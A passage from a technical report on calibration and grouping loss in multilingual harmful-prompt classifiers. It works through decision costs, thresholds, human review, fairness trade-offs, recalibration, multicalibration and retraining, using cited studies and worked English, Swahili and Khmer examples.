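The base model, the general language model that developers fine-tune, strongly affects accuracy. All eight of Du and colleagues' models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The weakness existed before fine-tuning, since the original Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points in Tamil and the original Gemma 4 lost 3.9.

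Calibration depends more on what developers do with the base model. Two of the models built on Qwen3.8, Jeffan-27B-1211 and d3-ultra, lost similar amounts of accuracy in Tamil (15.0 and 16.1 points), but their calibration gaps were 2.8 and 10.9 points. Developers can apparently keep a fine-tuned model from being so overconfident in its wrong answers, even though fine-tuning can't fully repair the base model's Tamil.

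More training data in a language helps accuracy when the base model is weak. When Du and colleagues replaced 2,000 of 24,000 English fine-tuning items with Tamil ones, Qwen3.8's accuracy loss in Tamil fell from 19.6 to 13.9 points. Fine-tuning also reduced overconfidence, but adding other languages did not consistently improve calibration. Gemma 4's average calibration gap outside English was 3.0 points before fine-tuning, 2.1 after fine-tuning on English alone and 1.1 after fine-tuning on 13 other languages as well. Qwen3.8's gap was 0.9 points after fine-tuning on English alone and 1.0 with the other languages added.

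The data used to train the base model may matter more. Zhou and colleagues found that the difference in ECE between English and other languages was 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, whose data covered 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much training data overall, so the number of languages may not be the reason. On a multilingual reading test, LLaMA3 had better Brier scores in languages that are more common on the web, but the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

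The evidence on tokenisation is weaker. Words in less common languages often break into many small tokens. Bansal and Mishra suggest this is why CREST does worse in Icelandic than in Galician or Slovenian, which also use the Latin alphabet. They didn't test the explanation, and their results concern F1, not calibration.

Poor translations in the training data may be another cause. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), multilingual guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. But when Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from PolyGuard's training data, one version of the model got worse on most benchmarks and another improved.

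Wrong labels in the test data could make models look overconfident when they aren't. Suppose translation changes the meaning of 3% of the items so that the English label no longer fits. A model that answers the translated questions correctly would lose about 3 points of measured accuracy while its confidence stayed the same, which would add about 3 points to the gap between the two. Du and colleagues kept the original labels and didn't have native speakers review their own translations, so label errors might explain part of the average gap of 1.6 points. Label errors can't explain why, on the same Tamil items, the average gap was 5.3 points for the models built on Qwen3.8 and 1.5 for those built on Gemma 4.

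## What grouping loss costs when a score triggers a block or a review

A wrong score for Swahili prompts matters to an operator only if it changes whether they block or review those prompts. If the score is 0.2 and the real rate of harm is 0.5, the error makes no difference to an operator who would let the prompts through at either rate. How much grouping loss matters therefore depends on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

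### Choosing a threshold from costs

Write F for the cost of blocking a benign prompt and M for the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For a prompt with true probability Q, blocking has an expected cost of F(1 − Q) and passing has an expected cost of MQ. Blocking is at least as cheap as passing when

$$Q \ge t = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

With a false alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of 3, the threshold t is 0.25, so the operator should block some prompts that are probably benign. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies. If BanglaVeilGuard's scores were calibrated, its thresholds of 0.43 and 0.35 would suit operators whose miss cost is about 1.3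 and 1.9 times their false alarm cost, respectively.

Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A well-known credit dataset came with a cost of 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. An operator could make a similar mistake by assuming that correct blocks cost nothing. If every block costs 1, perhaps because someone has to handle the appeal, then blocking is worthwhile only when 3Q is at least 1, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.33.

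### Two sources of excess cost

Nobody knows Q, so operators have to apply the threshold to the score. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* compares the resulting expected loss with the expected loss of deciding from Q, and divides the difference into two parts.

The first part comes from miscalibration. For each prompt with score s, it is

$$(F+M)\,\lvert C(s)-t\rvert \quad \text{if } s \text{ and } C(s) \text{ are on different sides of } t$$

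and zero otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and prompts that score 0.3 have an observed rate of 0.2. The operator blocks them, although passing them would be cheaper by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per prompt. A score of 0.9 with an observed rate of 0.6 is much further off but costs nothing, because both numbers call for a block.

Recalibration removes this part of the cost. Moving the threshold on the original scores also removes it, provided that the observed rate never falls as the score rises. Applying t to recalibrated scores provably has the lowest cost of any rule that uses only the score.

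The second part comes from grouping loss, and it remains after recalibration:

$$(F+M)\;E\big[\,\lvert Q-t\rvert \text{ for prompts whose } Q \text{ is on the other side of } t \text{ from } C(s)\,\big]$$

The average includes all prompts with score s, and those on the correct side of the threshold count as zero. Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can remove this loss, because both treat prompts with the same score alike.

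### The English and Swahili example with costs

The invented classifier that gives English and Swahili prompts a score of 0.2 or 0.7 is calibrated overall, so none of its loss comes from miscalibration. With a threshold of 0.25, the operator passes every prompt scored 0.2 and blocks every prompt scored 0.7.

| Score | Language | Prompts | Observed rate | Cost of passing them | Cost of blocking them |
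| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | English | 500 | 0.14 | 210 | 430 |
| 0.2 | Swahili | 100 | 0.50 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.7 | English | 300 | 0.65 | 585 | 105 |
| 0.7 | Swahili | 100 | 0.85 | 255 | 15 |

The operator's total loss is 210 + 150 + 105 + 15 = 480 per 1,000 prompts. The only wrong decision is to pass the 100 Swahili prompts scored 0.2. Passing them adds 150 to the total and blocking them would add 50, so the mistake accounts for 100, about a fifth of the total. Lowering the threshold below 0.2 would block these prompts, but it would also block the 500 English prompts with the same score and raise the total to 600.

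### Bounds on the cost

An auditor who has measured the rate in each subgroup can add up the costs as in this table. Sometimes, though, only the size of the grouping loss is known, for example from two labels per prompt. The same grouping loss can be cheap or expensive, depending on which prompts cause it, so *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives a lower and an upper bound. Write GL for the grouping loss at a score and C for the observed rate there. The lower bound on the cost per prompt is

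$$(F+M)\,\max(0,\ \text{GL}-V)$$

Here V is the distance between C and the threshold t, multiplied by C if C is below t and by 1 − C otherwise. It is the largest variance the true probabilities can have while all being on the same side of the threshold as their average. If the variance exceeds V, some prompts have true probabilities on the other side.

In the example, the grouping loss explained by language at a score of 0.2 is 0.018, and V is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010. The bound is therefore 4 × (0.018 − 0.010) = 0.032 per prompt, or 19.2 for the 600 prompts. At a score of 0.7, V is 0.135, far more than the grouping loss of 0.0075, so the bound is uninformative.

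The bound is far below the actual excess of 100 because it is calculated for the true probabilities that give the smallest excess with the same average and variance. In that case, about 139 of the 600 prompts have a true probability of 0, 454 have 0.25, and 6.4 have 1, meaning they are certain to be harmful. Prompts at 0.25 have the same expected loss whether the operator passes or blocks them, so only the 6.4 harmful prompts add to the excess, at 3 each. In the actual example, 100 prompts have a rate of 0.50, well above the threshold.

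The upper bound assumes the most expensive arrangement instead:

$$\tfrac12 (F+M)\left(\sqrt{\text{GL}+(C-t)^2}-\lvert C-t\rvert\right)$$

For the example, it is about 112 at a score of 0.2 and 7 at 0.7. The excess from ignoring language must therefore be between 19 and 118 per 1,000 prompts. These figures use only the grouping loss that language explains, so differences between prompts in the same language could add to this excess.

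A lower bound of zero does not mean that the excess cost is small. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts scored 0.02, half of the 1,000 Khmer prompts were harmful. At the same costs as before, passing the Khmer prompts costs 1,500 and blocking them would cost 500, so the excess is 1,000. The lower bound is still zero, because the grouping loss (0.0023) is less than V (0.0046). The upper bound is 1,001, almost exactly the actual excess.

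V is zero when the observed rate equals the threshold, so any grouping loss at that point adds to the cost. If F + M = 4, a grouping loss of 0.01 there adds between 0.04 and 0.2 to the cost per prompt.

### Tests on hate-speech detectors

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* tested whether these quantities predict how much an operator would gain from improving a classifier. It combined its six hate-speech detectors and 14 datasets with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, and tried nine ways of improving the scores.

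The estimated loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in what operators would gain from recalibrating with isotonic regression. ECE and similar measures predicted the gain very poorly. They count errors at every score, including those that don't change any decision.

The researchers estimated the cost of grouping loss as the midpoint of the two bounds. The sum of this estimate and the miscalibration cost explained 83% of the variation in the gain from fine-tuning, compared with about 60% for the miscalibration cost alone. The Brier score, ECE and ranking measures each explained at most 20%. Actual gains beyond recalibration tended to be higher than the estimates, as expected if the estimator finds only part of the grouping loss.

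Isotonic regression improved decisions at least as much as each of the other four recalibration methods. Fine-tuning improved decisions more, and so did training a second model on the detector's score and internal representation of the text. One version of the second model took ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression, so it is useful to know in advance whether the gain justifies the extra computation.

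These results may overstate the problem for a guard model used on text like its training data. One of the six detectors was built for Portuguese and another for Tamil mixed with English, but the datasets appear to be mostly English. Some of the datasets also combine others, so the tests aren't fully independent.

### When a change of threshold makes grouping loss costly

Grouping loss does not make decisions worse if every prompt's true probability is on the same side of the threshold as its calibrated score. Changing the threshold can change whether this condition holds, even if the classifier and its grouping loss stay the same. The next table keeps the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and varies the penalty for a miss in the English and Swahili example.

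| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Wrong decision | Excess cost per 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.10 | None | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | Blocks English prompts scored 0.2 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Passes Swahili prompts scored 0.2 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Passes Swahili prompts scored 0.2 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Passes Swahili prompts scored 0.7 | 6 |

An operator that considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad loses nothing by ignoring language. Suppose it then connects the classifier to a more capable AI system and decides that a miss is now three times as bad as a false alarm. It correctly lowers the threshold to 0.25, but now incurs an excess loss of 100. An audit of decisions at the old threshold would have found no problem. The group that gets the wrong treatment can also change with the threshold. At 0.17, it is English speakers.

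Splitting prompts into smaller subgroups can reveal further costs. In the earlier split of the English prompts scored 0.2, the misuse rates were 4% for 250 coding questions and 24% for 250 questions about medicines. The split makes no difference at a threshold of 0.25, because both rates are below it. At 0.17, the operator blocks the coding questions at a cost of 240, although passing them would cost only 50. This raises the measured excess cost to 190, from 80 when the English prompts are treated as one group.

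### Sending uncertain prompts to human review

Human review can reduce the cost of grouping loss, because reviewers can treat prompts with the same score differently. Suppose a review costs 0.4 and reviewers are always right. With a miss cost of 3 and a false alarm cost of 1, review is the cheapest option for true probabilities between 0.13 and 0.6. A score of 0.2 is in this range, so the operator reviews all 600 prompts with that score. This costs 240, compared with 360 for passing them, and knowing the language would not improve any of these decisions.

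If a review costs 0.65 instead, the range shrinks to between 0.22 and 0.35. Neither of the classifier's scores falls in that range, so reviewers see no prompts and the excess of 100 returns. A range around the threshold covers the scores where grouping loss is most likely to be expensive, but it misses subgroups whose scores are far too low, so reviewers would probably never see the Khmer prompts scored 0.02.

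Few operators could have people read 60% of all prompts. If reviewers have time for only 100 and pick them at random from those scored 0.2, they will find about 20 harmful ones. If they instead pick the 100 Swahili prompts with that score, they will find 50. The same number of reviews then avoids a loss of 150 from missed prompts instead of 60. Similarly, in Hu's test, OLMo had fewer remaining errors when reviewers took the least confident half of each benchmark.

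### Calibration within groups and equal error rates

Correcting the scores for each language lowers the total cost but can make the classifier treat harmless users less equally. In the example, before the correction, the operator blocks 20% of benign English prompts and 23% of benign Swahili ones. If the Swahili scores are changed to the real rates of 0.50 and 0.85, both are above the threshold of 0.25, so the operator blocks every Swahili prompt. This lowers the total cost from 480 to 380 but raises the false positive rate for Swahili from 23% to 100%.

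Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They considered three conditions, which for prompts in two languages would be:

- The scores are calibrated within each language.
- Benign prompts have the same average score in both languages.
- Harmful prompts have the same average score in both languages.

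All three can hold only if the classifier is perfect or both languages have the same prevalence of harmful prompts. To see why, write x for the average score of benign prompts, y for that of harmful prompts, and π for the prevalence in one language. Calibration makes the average score in that language equal to π, so

$$(1-\pi)\,x+\pi\,y=\pi, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-y)$$

If x and y are the same in both languages but π differs, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. In the example, 33% of English prompts and 68% of Swahili prompts are harmful. With scores calibrated in each language, benign prompts score 0.24 on average in English and 0.58 in Swahili.

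*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves a related result for decisions at a threshold. If p is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-p}{p}\times\text{recall}$$

Suppose that in each of two languages, a classifier catches 70% of harmful prompts, and 80% of the prompts it blocks are harmful. If 1% of prompts are harmful in the first language and 10% in the second, the false positive rates are 0.18% and 1.9%. A harmless prompt is thus about eleven times as likely to be blocked in the second language, even though blocks are equally likely to be correct in both.

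The conflict is slightly weaker if the operator wants calibrated scores but needs equal error rates only for its decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that both are possible at a single threshold t if the classifier has enough information. In each group, the harmful share must be at least t among blocked prompts and below t among passed ones. The English and Swahili classifier can't meet this condition without blocking every prompt, because half of even the lower-scoring Swahili prompts are harmful. A classifier that could identify safer Swahili prompts might be able to meet it. Equal error rates would still generally require some decisions that don't minimize expected loss.

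### What an operator should prefer

Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one criterion over the other. The debate grew out of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* that COMPAS was calibrated for black and white defendants. Yet among those who were not rearrested, 44.9% of black defendants had been labelled high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

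Long argues that a fair procedure requires calibration but not equal false positive rates. Equalising those rates would require different thresholds, so an operator would block some prompts in one language and pass prompts that are just as likely to be harmful in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel also favour a single threshold, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They point out that COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. Among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A single threshold on those scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

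But Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration is enough. A bank could base its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same for every ethnic group, the scores would be calibrated for all of them, but the bank would still refuse reliable borrowers in poorer areas. Similarly, a guard model that scored every Swahili prompt at 0.675 would be calibrated for Swahili but couldn't separate harmless prompts from harmful ones.

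In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about how to act. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, she considers that a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof of it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) adds that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better data on the group with the worst predictions, because that group then limits how well the whole system can perform.

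The case for a single threshold seems strong for topics. Few people would object if an operator blocked a larger share of harmless questions about explosives than of harmless questions about cooking. A single threshold is harder to justify for languages, because the same people face the false alarms repeatedly. Blocking all Swahili prompts would leave Swahili speakers without a service, so a constant cost of 1 per false alarm is probably too low. If the cost of wrongly blocking a Swahili prompt is above 3, passing the Swahili prompts scored 0.2 has a lower expected cost than blocking them.

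The operator could also review those 100 prompts at a cost of 0.4 each, for a total of 40, which is less than the 50 for blocking them. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would stop the 50 harmful prompts and let the 50 benign ones through, which would bring the false positive rate for Swahili back down to 23%.

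## Correcting scores within subgroups

An operator can work around the classifier's wrong scores on Swahili prompts by sending those prompts to reviewers, or can correct the scores. The correction has to depend on something besides the score, such as the prompt's language. It tends to need more labels as it uses more of this additional information.

### Why ordinary recalibration leaves grouping loss in place

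Recalibration replaces each score s with a new score g(s). With temperature scaling, different old scores always get different new ones, so the prompts that share g(s) are exactly the prompts that shared s. Neither these sets of prompts nor their true probabilities have changed, so the grouping loss stays the same:

$$E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid g(S))] = E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S)]$$

Other methods merge scores. Histogram binning gives every prompt in a bin the bin's observed rate, and isotonic regression usually gives a single value to a whole range of scores. The law of total variance then adds a term:

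$$E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid g(S))] = E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S)] + E[\operatorname{Var}(C(S) \mid g(S))]$$

The extra term is the variance of the old observed rates among scores that now have the same value. It can't be negative, so merging never lowers the grouping loss. It is zero only if the merged scores had the same observed rate. In the English and Swahili example, giving every prompt a score of 0.4 would raise the explained grouping loss from 0.0138 to 0.0738, and the reliability diagram would still show perfect calibration.

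Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023), in *Beyond Probability Partitions*, use an image classifier that separates five kinds of object from five others to show the problem. After they recalibrated it by isotonic regression on the test labels themselves, its reliability diagram was nearly perfect, but it was still clearly underconfident on pictures of six of the ten kinds and overconfident on the other four.

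Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, estimated the grouping loss in language models' confidence in their answers to questions about people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. Isotonic regression brought the calibration loss below 0.01 in all 17 combinations of model, confidence measure and question type. The estimated grouping loss rose in ten of them, with the largest increase, from 0.047 to 0.088, for LLaMA-7B's answers about composers. It fell in six, but the true grouping loss can't fall, so those decreases must be estimation error, and some of the increases may be too.

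### A separate correction for each subgroup

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the scores for each language separately. In the example, the English scores of 0.2 and 0.7 become 0.14 and 0.65, and the Swahili ones become 0.50 and 0.85. The overall Brier score falls from 0.18 to 0.1662. Most of the improvement is in Swahili, where the Brier score falls from 0.245 to 0.189, while in English it falls from 0.164 to 0.161.

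Fitting a separate temperature for each language needs the fewest labels, because it sets only one number per language, but it couldn't make this correction. A temperature moves all scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it, and never across it. The Swahili score of 0.2 has to move towards 0.5, while 0.7 has to move away. Temperatures suit a model that is overconfident in both of its answers, the error that Du and colleagues reduced with 500 labelled items per language. Platt scaling can correct scores that are all too low, because it multiplies the logit of the score by one constant and then adds another. Multiplying by 0.78 and adding 1.08 turns 0.2 into 0.50 and 0.7 into 0.85.

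A full calibration curve can follow any pattern of errors but needs more labels. Suppose an operator measures the rate of harm at one score in one language from n labels and uses it as the new score. If the real rate is r, the measured rate has an average squared error of r(1 − r)/n, while the old score s has a squared error of (s − r)². The correction therefore lowers the expected Brier score only if

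$$n > \frac{r(1-r)}{(s-r)^2}$$

For Swahili prompts, this takes about 3 labels at a score of 0.2 and 6 at 0.7. For English prompts, whose scores are already nearly right, it takes about 34 and 91. An audit needs many more labels than this to show that an error exists. But an operator doesn't know in advance which scores are wrong, and if a score is exactly right, no number of labels will improve it. An operator who adjusted ten scores in each of 20 languages, with a dozen labels per combination, could easily make the classifier worse.

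Chen and colleagues used a decision tree to split questions into eight subgroups based on the language model's internal representation of each question, then fitted a separate isotonic curve to each subgroup. This improved the Brier score over a single curve in all 17 combinations, typically by about 0.01. For LLaMA-7B on composers, the Brier score fell from 0.339 to 0.271 and the estimated grouping loss from 0.088 to 0.009. Calibration also improved for people of different nationalities, although nationality wasn't one of the tree's inputs.

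With the extra curves, calibration loss was slightly higher than with a single curve in 13 of the 17 combinations, as you would expect when each curve has fewer labels. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores measure confidence in an answer, so the results support the approach but are weaker evidence of how much it would help a guard model.

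Yang and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the groups, but fitted only a temperature in each. They divided the images into two groups in 20 different ways and averaged the corrected probabilities. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the calibration error by only 5% on average compared with using a single temperature.

### Multicalibration

Separate curves work for subgroups that don't overlap. A Swahili question about chemistry belongs to two subgroups, and the curve for Swahili may give it a different score from the curve for chemistry. Multicalibration gives each question one score and requires the scores to be calibrated in both subgroups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2018). They proved that it can be achieved for any collection of large subgroups, with a predictor only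 slightly more complex than the description of the subgroups.

The restriction to large subgroups matters because definitions of multicalibration allow some error, which can be larger in smaller subgroups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) allows a calibration loss within each subgroup of up to α divided by the subgroup's share of the data. With α = 0.001, a subgroup with half of all prompts can have a loss of 0.002, a typical gap of 4.5 percentage points. A language with 1% of the prompts, perhaps Khmer, can have a loss of 0.1, a typical gap of 32 points, which would make the classifier useless in that language even though it counts as multicalibrated.

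The usual algorithm repeatedly patches the worst error it can find. In the version that Fedorova and colleagues use, the steps are:

1. Round the scores to a limited set of values.
2. For every combination of subgroup and score, measure the observed rate of harm.
3. Multiply the squared gap between score and rate by the combination's share of all prompts. This is the value of the patch.
4. Take the combination with the highest value and replace its score with the observed rate.
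5. Repeat from step 2 until every subgroup is within the tolerance.

Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly its value. The Brier score can't go below zero, and while any subgroup is outside the tolerance there is still a sizeable patch to make, so the process has to end. In the English and Swahili example, it goes like this:

| Patch | New score | Value of the patch | Brier score afterwards |
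| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili prompts scored 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0090 | 0.1710 |
| Swahili prompts scored 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.0023 | 0.1688 |
| English prompts scored 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.0018 | 0.1670 |
| English prompts scored 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.0008 | 0.1662 |

With α = 0.001, the algorithm would stop after the third patch and leave the last English score at 0.7.

To correct the scores of new prompts, the operator has to keep the patches in a list and apply them in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode omits this step.

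When subgroups overlap, patching one can let the algorithm correct errors in others. In the earlier example, 400 prompts were scored 0.3. Half of the English chemistry prompts and half of the Swahili prompts on other topics were harmful, but only a tenth of the rest were. If the subgroups are English, Swahili, chemistry and other topics, the algorithm finds nothing to patch, because the rate of harmful prompts is 0.3 in all four. Adding English chemistry as a fifth subgroup lets it correct all four combinations of language and topic. It first moves the English chemistry prompts to 0.5. The only English prompts still scored 0.3 are then those on other topics, which have a rate of 0.1, so the algorithm can patch them too. It can then patch the Swahili chemistry prompts, and finally the Swahili prompts on other topics.

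Adding a subgroup can also make the final result worse, even though every patch lowers the Brier score. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs, whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6 and whose scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only subgroup contains the first two inputs, the algorithm corrects both exactly and ends with a Brier score of 0.13. If "all inputs" is added as a second subgroup, the most valuable patch raises the two scores of 0.2 to 0.8, the average of their true probabilities. The second input already has a score of 0.8, so all three inputs now have the same score. At the loose tolerance in the example, the algorithm stops there, with a Brier score of 0.32. A tighter tolerance wouldn't help much, because the first two inputs belong to the same subgroups, and once they have the same score, no patch can separate them.

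Multicalibration isn't always worth the data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Hansen and colleagues (2024), ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration on some benchmarks than setting aside part of the data for a multicalibration step. This is likely because the data set aside can't be used for training, and a better-trained model may have less grouping loss before any correction. Operators should therefore compare both approaches on held-out labels before adopting a multicalibration step. The loss of training data matters less for operators using a commercial classifier they can't retrain, because they can use all their labels for correction.

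### Regions instead of named subgroups

The partition-based method in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* reuses the regions from the grouping-loss estimator, with at most five regions in each of 15 score bins. It replaces each text's score with the observed rate in that text's region.

If the rates are exact, the new scores are calibrated and have less grouping loss. Within a region, the average true probability equals the new score by construction. Texts from different regions may end up with the same new score, but then their regions have the same average, so combining them adds no variance between regions. The explained part of the grouping loss is therefore gone, and the residual part, the variance within regions, is unchanged:

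$$\text{new grouping loss} = \text{old grouping loss} - E[(C_G - C)^2]$$

Here G is the region. Correcting by language uses the same method with two languages as the regions, so it lowered the Brier score by 0.0138, the grouping loss that language explains.

There are up to 75 rates to estimate, so the method includes a safeguard. It corrects a bin by region only if the estimated harm from grouping loss in that bin exceeds a set limit. If the overall estimated harm is below that limit, it ignores the regions and uses ordinary isotonic regression. In the hate-speech tests, the method took less computing time than fine-tuning or training a second model, but it improved decisions less.

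An operator who can't change the scores can get the same decisions by moving the threshold for each region. For example, the correction would lower the score by 0.06 for English prompts scored 0.2, so the operator would instead raise the threshold for those prompts by 0.06, from 0.25 to 0.31.

### Correcting by topic and by reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues tested whether it helps to add subgroups that are not of interest in themselves. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks and then gave a probability that each answer was right. The topics were clusters of similar questions. The extra subgroups came from ten yes/no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or treated several answers as plausible. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, answered the yes/no questions from the reasoning alone.

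In one result, errors cancelled out within a single topic and score range. After multicalibration by topic, answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise. Average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

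The percentages imply only 87 answers, 34 of one kind and 53 of the other. The difference is still more than four standard errors, although the researchers probably picked a striking case from many combinations. After correction for sampling error, this one question explains a grouping loss of about 0.04, equivalent to a typical gap of 19 points, in a bin that an audit by topic would have passed.

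Adding the reasoning subgroups also improved the results overall. The table gives Brier scores on answers the researchers had not used to fit the corrections.

| Benchmark | No correction | One correction for all answers | Corrected by topic | Corrected by topic and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
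| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Correcting scores within the reasoning subgroups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone. But most of the total improvement came from the single correction for all answers, because the original scores were very badly calibrated. Cruder subgroups, based on the length of the reasoning and how often it contains words like "perhaps" and "however", also beat topics alone on all four benchmarks, but by less.

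Correcting scores by reasoning, without using topics, also improved calibration within topics, which suggests that similar errors occur across topics. But it helped less than correcting by topic. On PopQA, the calibration loss in the worst topic was 0.436 with a single correction, 0.192 with correction by reasoning and 0.090 with correction by topic. An operator who needs good calibration in Swahili should therefore include Swahili as a subgroup rather than rely on corrections for other subgroups.

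The closest test to misuse classification used BeaverTails. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether a response to a user's request was safe, then gave a probability. Fedorova and colleagues compared this probability with the human label of the response. They used the same ten questions about the reasoning and added five about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm.

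| Correction | Brier score | Average calibration loss within topics | Calibration loss in the worst topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Topics and 10 questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and 15 questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

The correction that used all 15 questions had the best overall Brier score, but its worst topic had a typical gap of 33 percentage points, up from 26 with topics alone. The increase could be chance, because the standard errors of the two losses are about 0.02. Small topics also inflate the worst topic's figure, since even a perfectly calibrated topic with 50 examples spread over ten bins would have a measured loss of about 0.03. Still, choosing a correction by its overall Brier score is risky, because that score can improve while calibration gets worse for the worst-served group.

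Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and an operator could try the same method on them. A misuse classifier that outputs only a score has no reasoning to examine.

### Retraining

The corrections so far require a person or a decision tree to divide the prompts into groups. Retraining can use any difference in the text, but it needs access to the model and usually more data.

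In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) retrained a small guard model that was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of input. They had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The training pushed the guard to represent all forms of a case alike. It also penalised the guard when its confidence didn't match how well it judged the other forms of the same case, and penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence.

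On three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input, the average ECE fell from 43.4% to 7.9%, compared with 18.5% when temperature scaling replaced the calibration penalty. F1 also rose by 45 points, which rescaling the scores by a temperature could not have achieved. The ECE barely changed on four sets of ordinary prompts, so the improvement was specific to unfamiliar inputs. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the improvement carries over to new kinds of harm. Translations of the same prompt could serve as the different forms, but they didn't test this.

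### Limits of a correction

Correcting scores by language fixes only the errors that language explains. Changing the English score of 0.2 to 0.14 makes it right for English as a whole but leaves it wrong for the coding questions (4% harmful) and the questions about medicines (24%).

An operator can't check a correction with the same labels that produced it. Replacing each score with the rate in the sample makes the calibration loss in that sample zero, whatever the real loss is. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that recalibration also needs representative data that the developer didn't use for training, and that with too little of it, the guarantees can be too weak to mean anything. If full labels are scarce, cheaper and less informative ones may help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses such weak labels to measure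 multicalibration and to correct scores. In its simulations, the measurement error still shrank only with the square root of the sample size.

Errors in identifying a prompt's language make a correction less accurate, especially for rare languages. Suppose that 1% of traffic is in Khmer, nearly all the rest is in English, and language-identification software labels 1% of English prompts as Khmer. About half of the prompts labeled Khmer are then in English. A correction fitted only to prompts known to be in Khmer would be wrong for that half. A correction fitted to all prompts labeled Khmer would be right on average, but Khmer and English prompts with the same original score would still get the same corrected score despite their different misuse rates.

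Users may also react to the correction. In the example with a threshold of 0.25, an operator who corrects the scores blocks every Swahili prompt but allows English prompts corrected to 0.14. Suppose 25 of the 50 people who sent harmful Swahili prompts with an original score of 0.2 switch to English, and the classifier gives their new prompts 0.2 as well. The share of harmful prompts at that score rises from 14% to 18% in English and falls from 50% to 33% in Swahili, so both corrections are now wrong. A correction based on something users can easily change will go out of date faster than one based on what they are asking for.

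Even without any such reaction, a correction can fail when the mix of prompts changes. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly and 83% of the MMLU ones, and the topic correction fitted on PopQA raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. Correcting by both topic and reasoning gave a score of 0.269, which is still worse than no correction. In the other 11 pairings, correcting by both was better than no correction.

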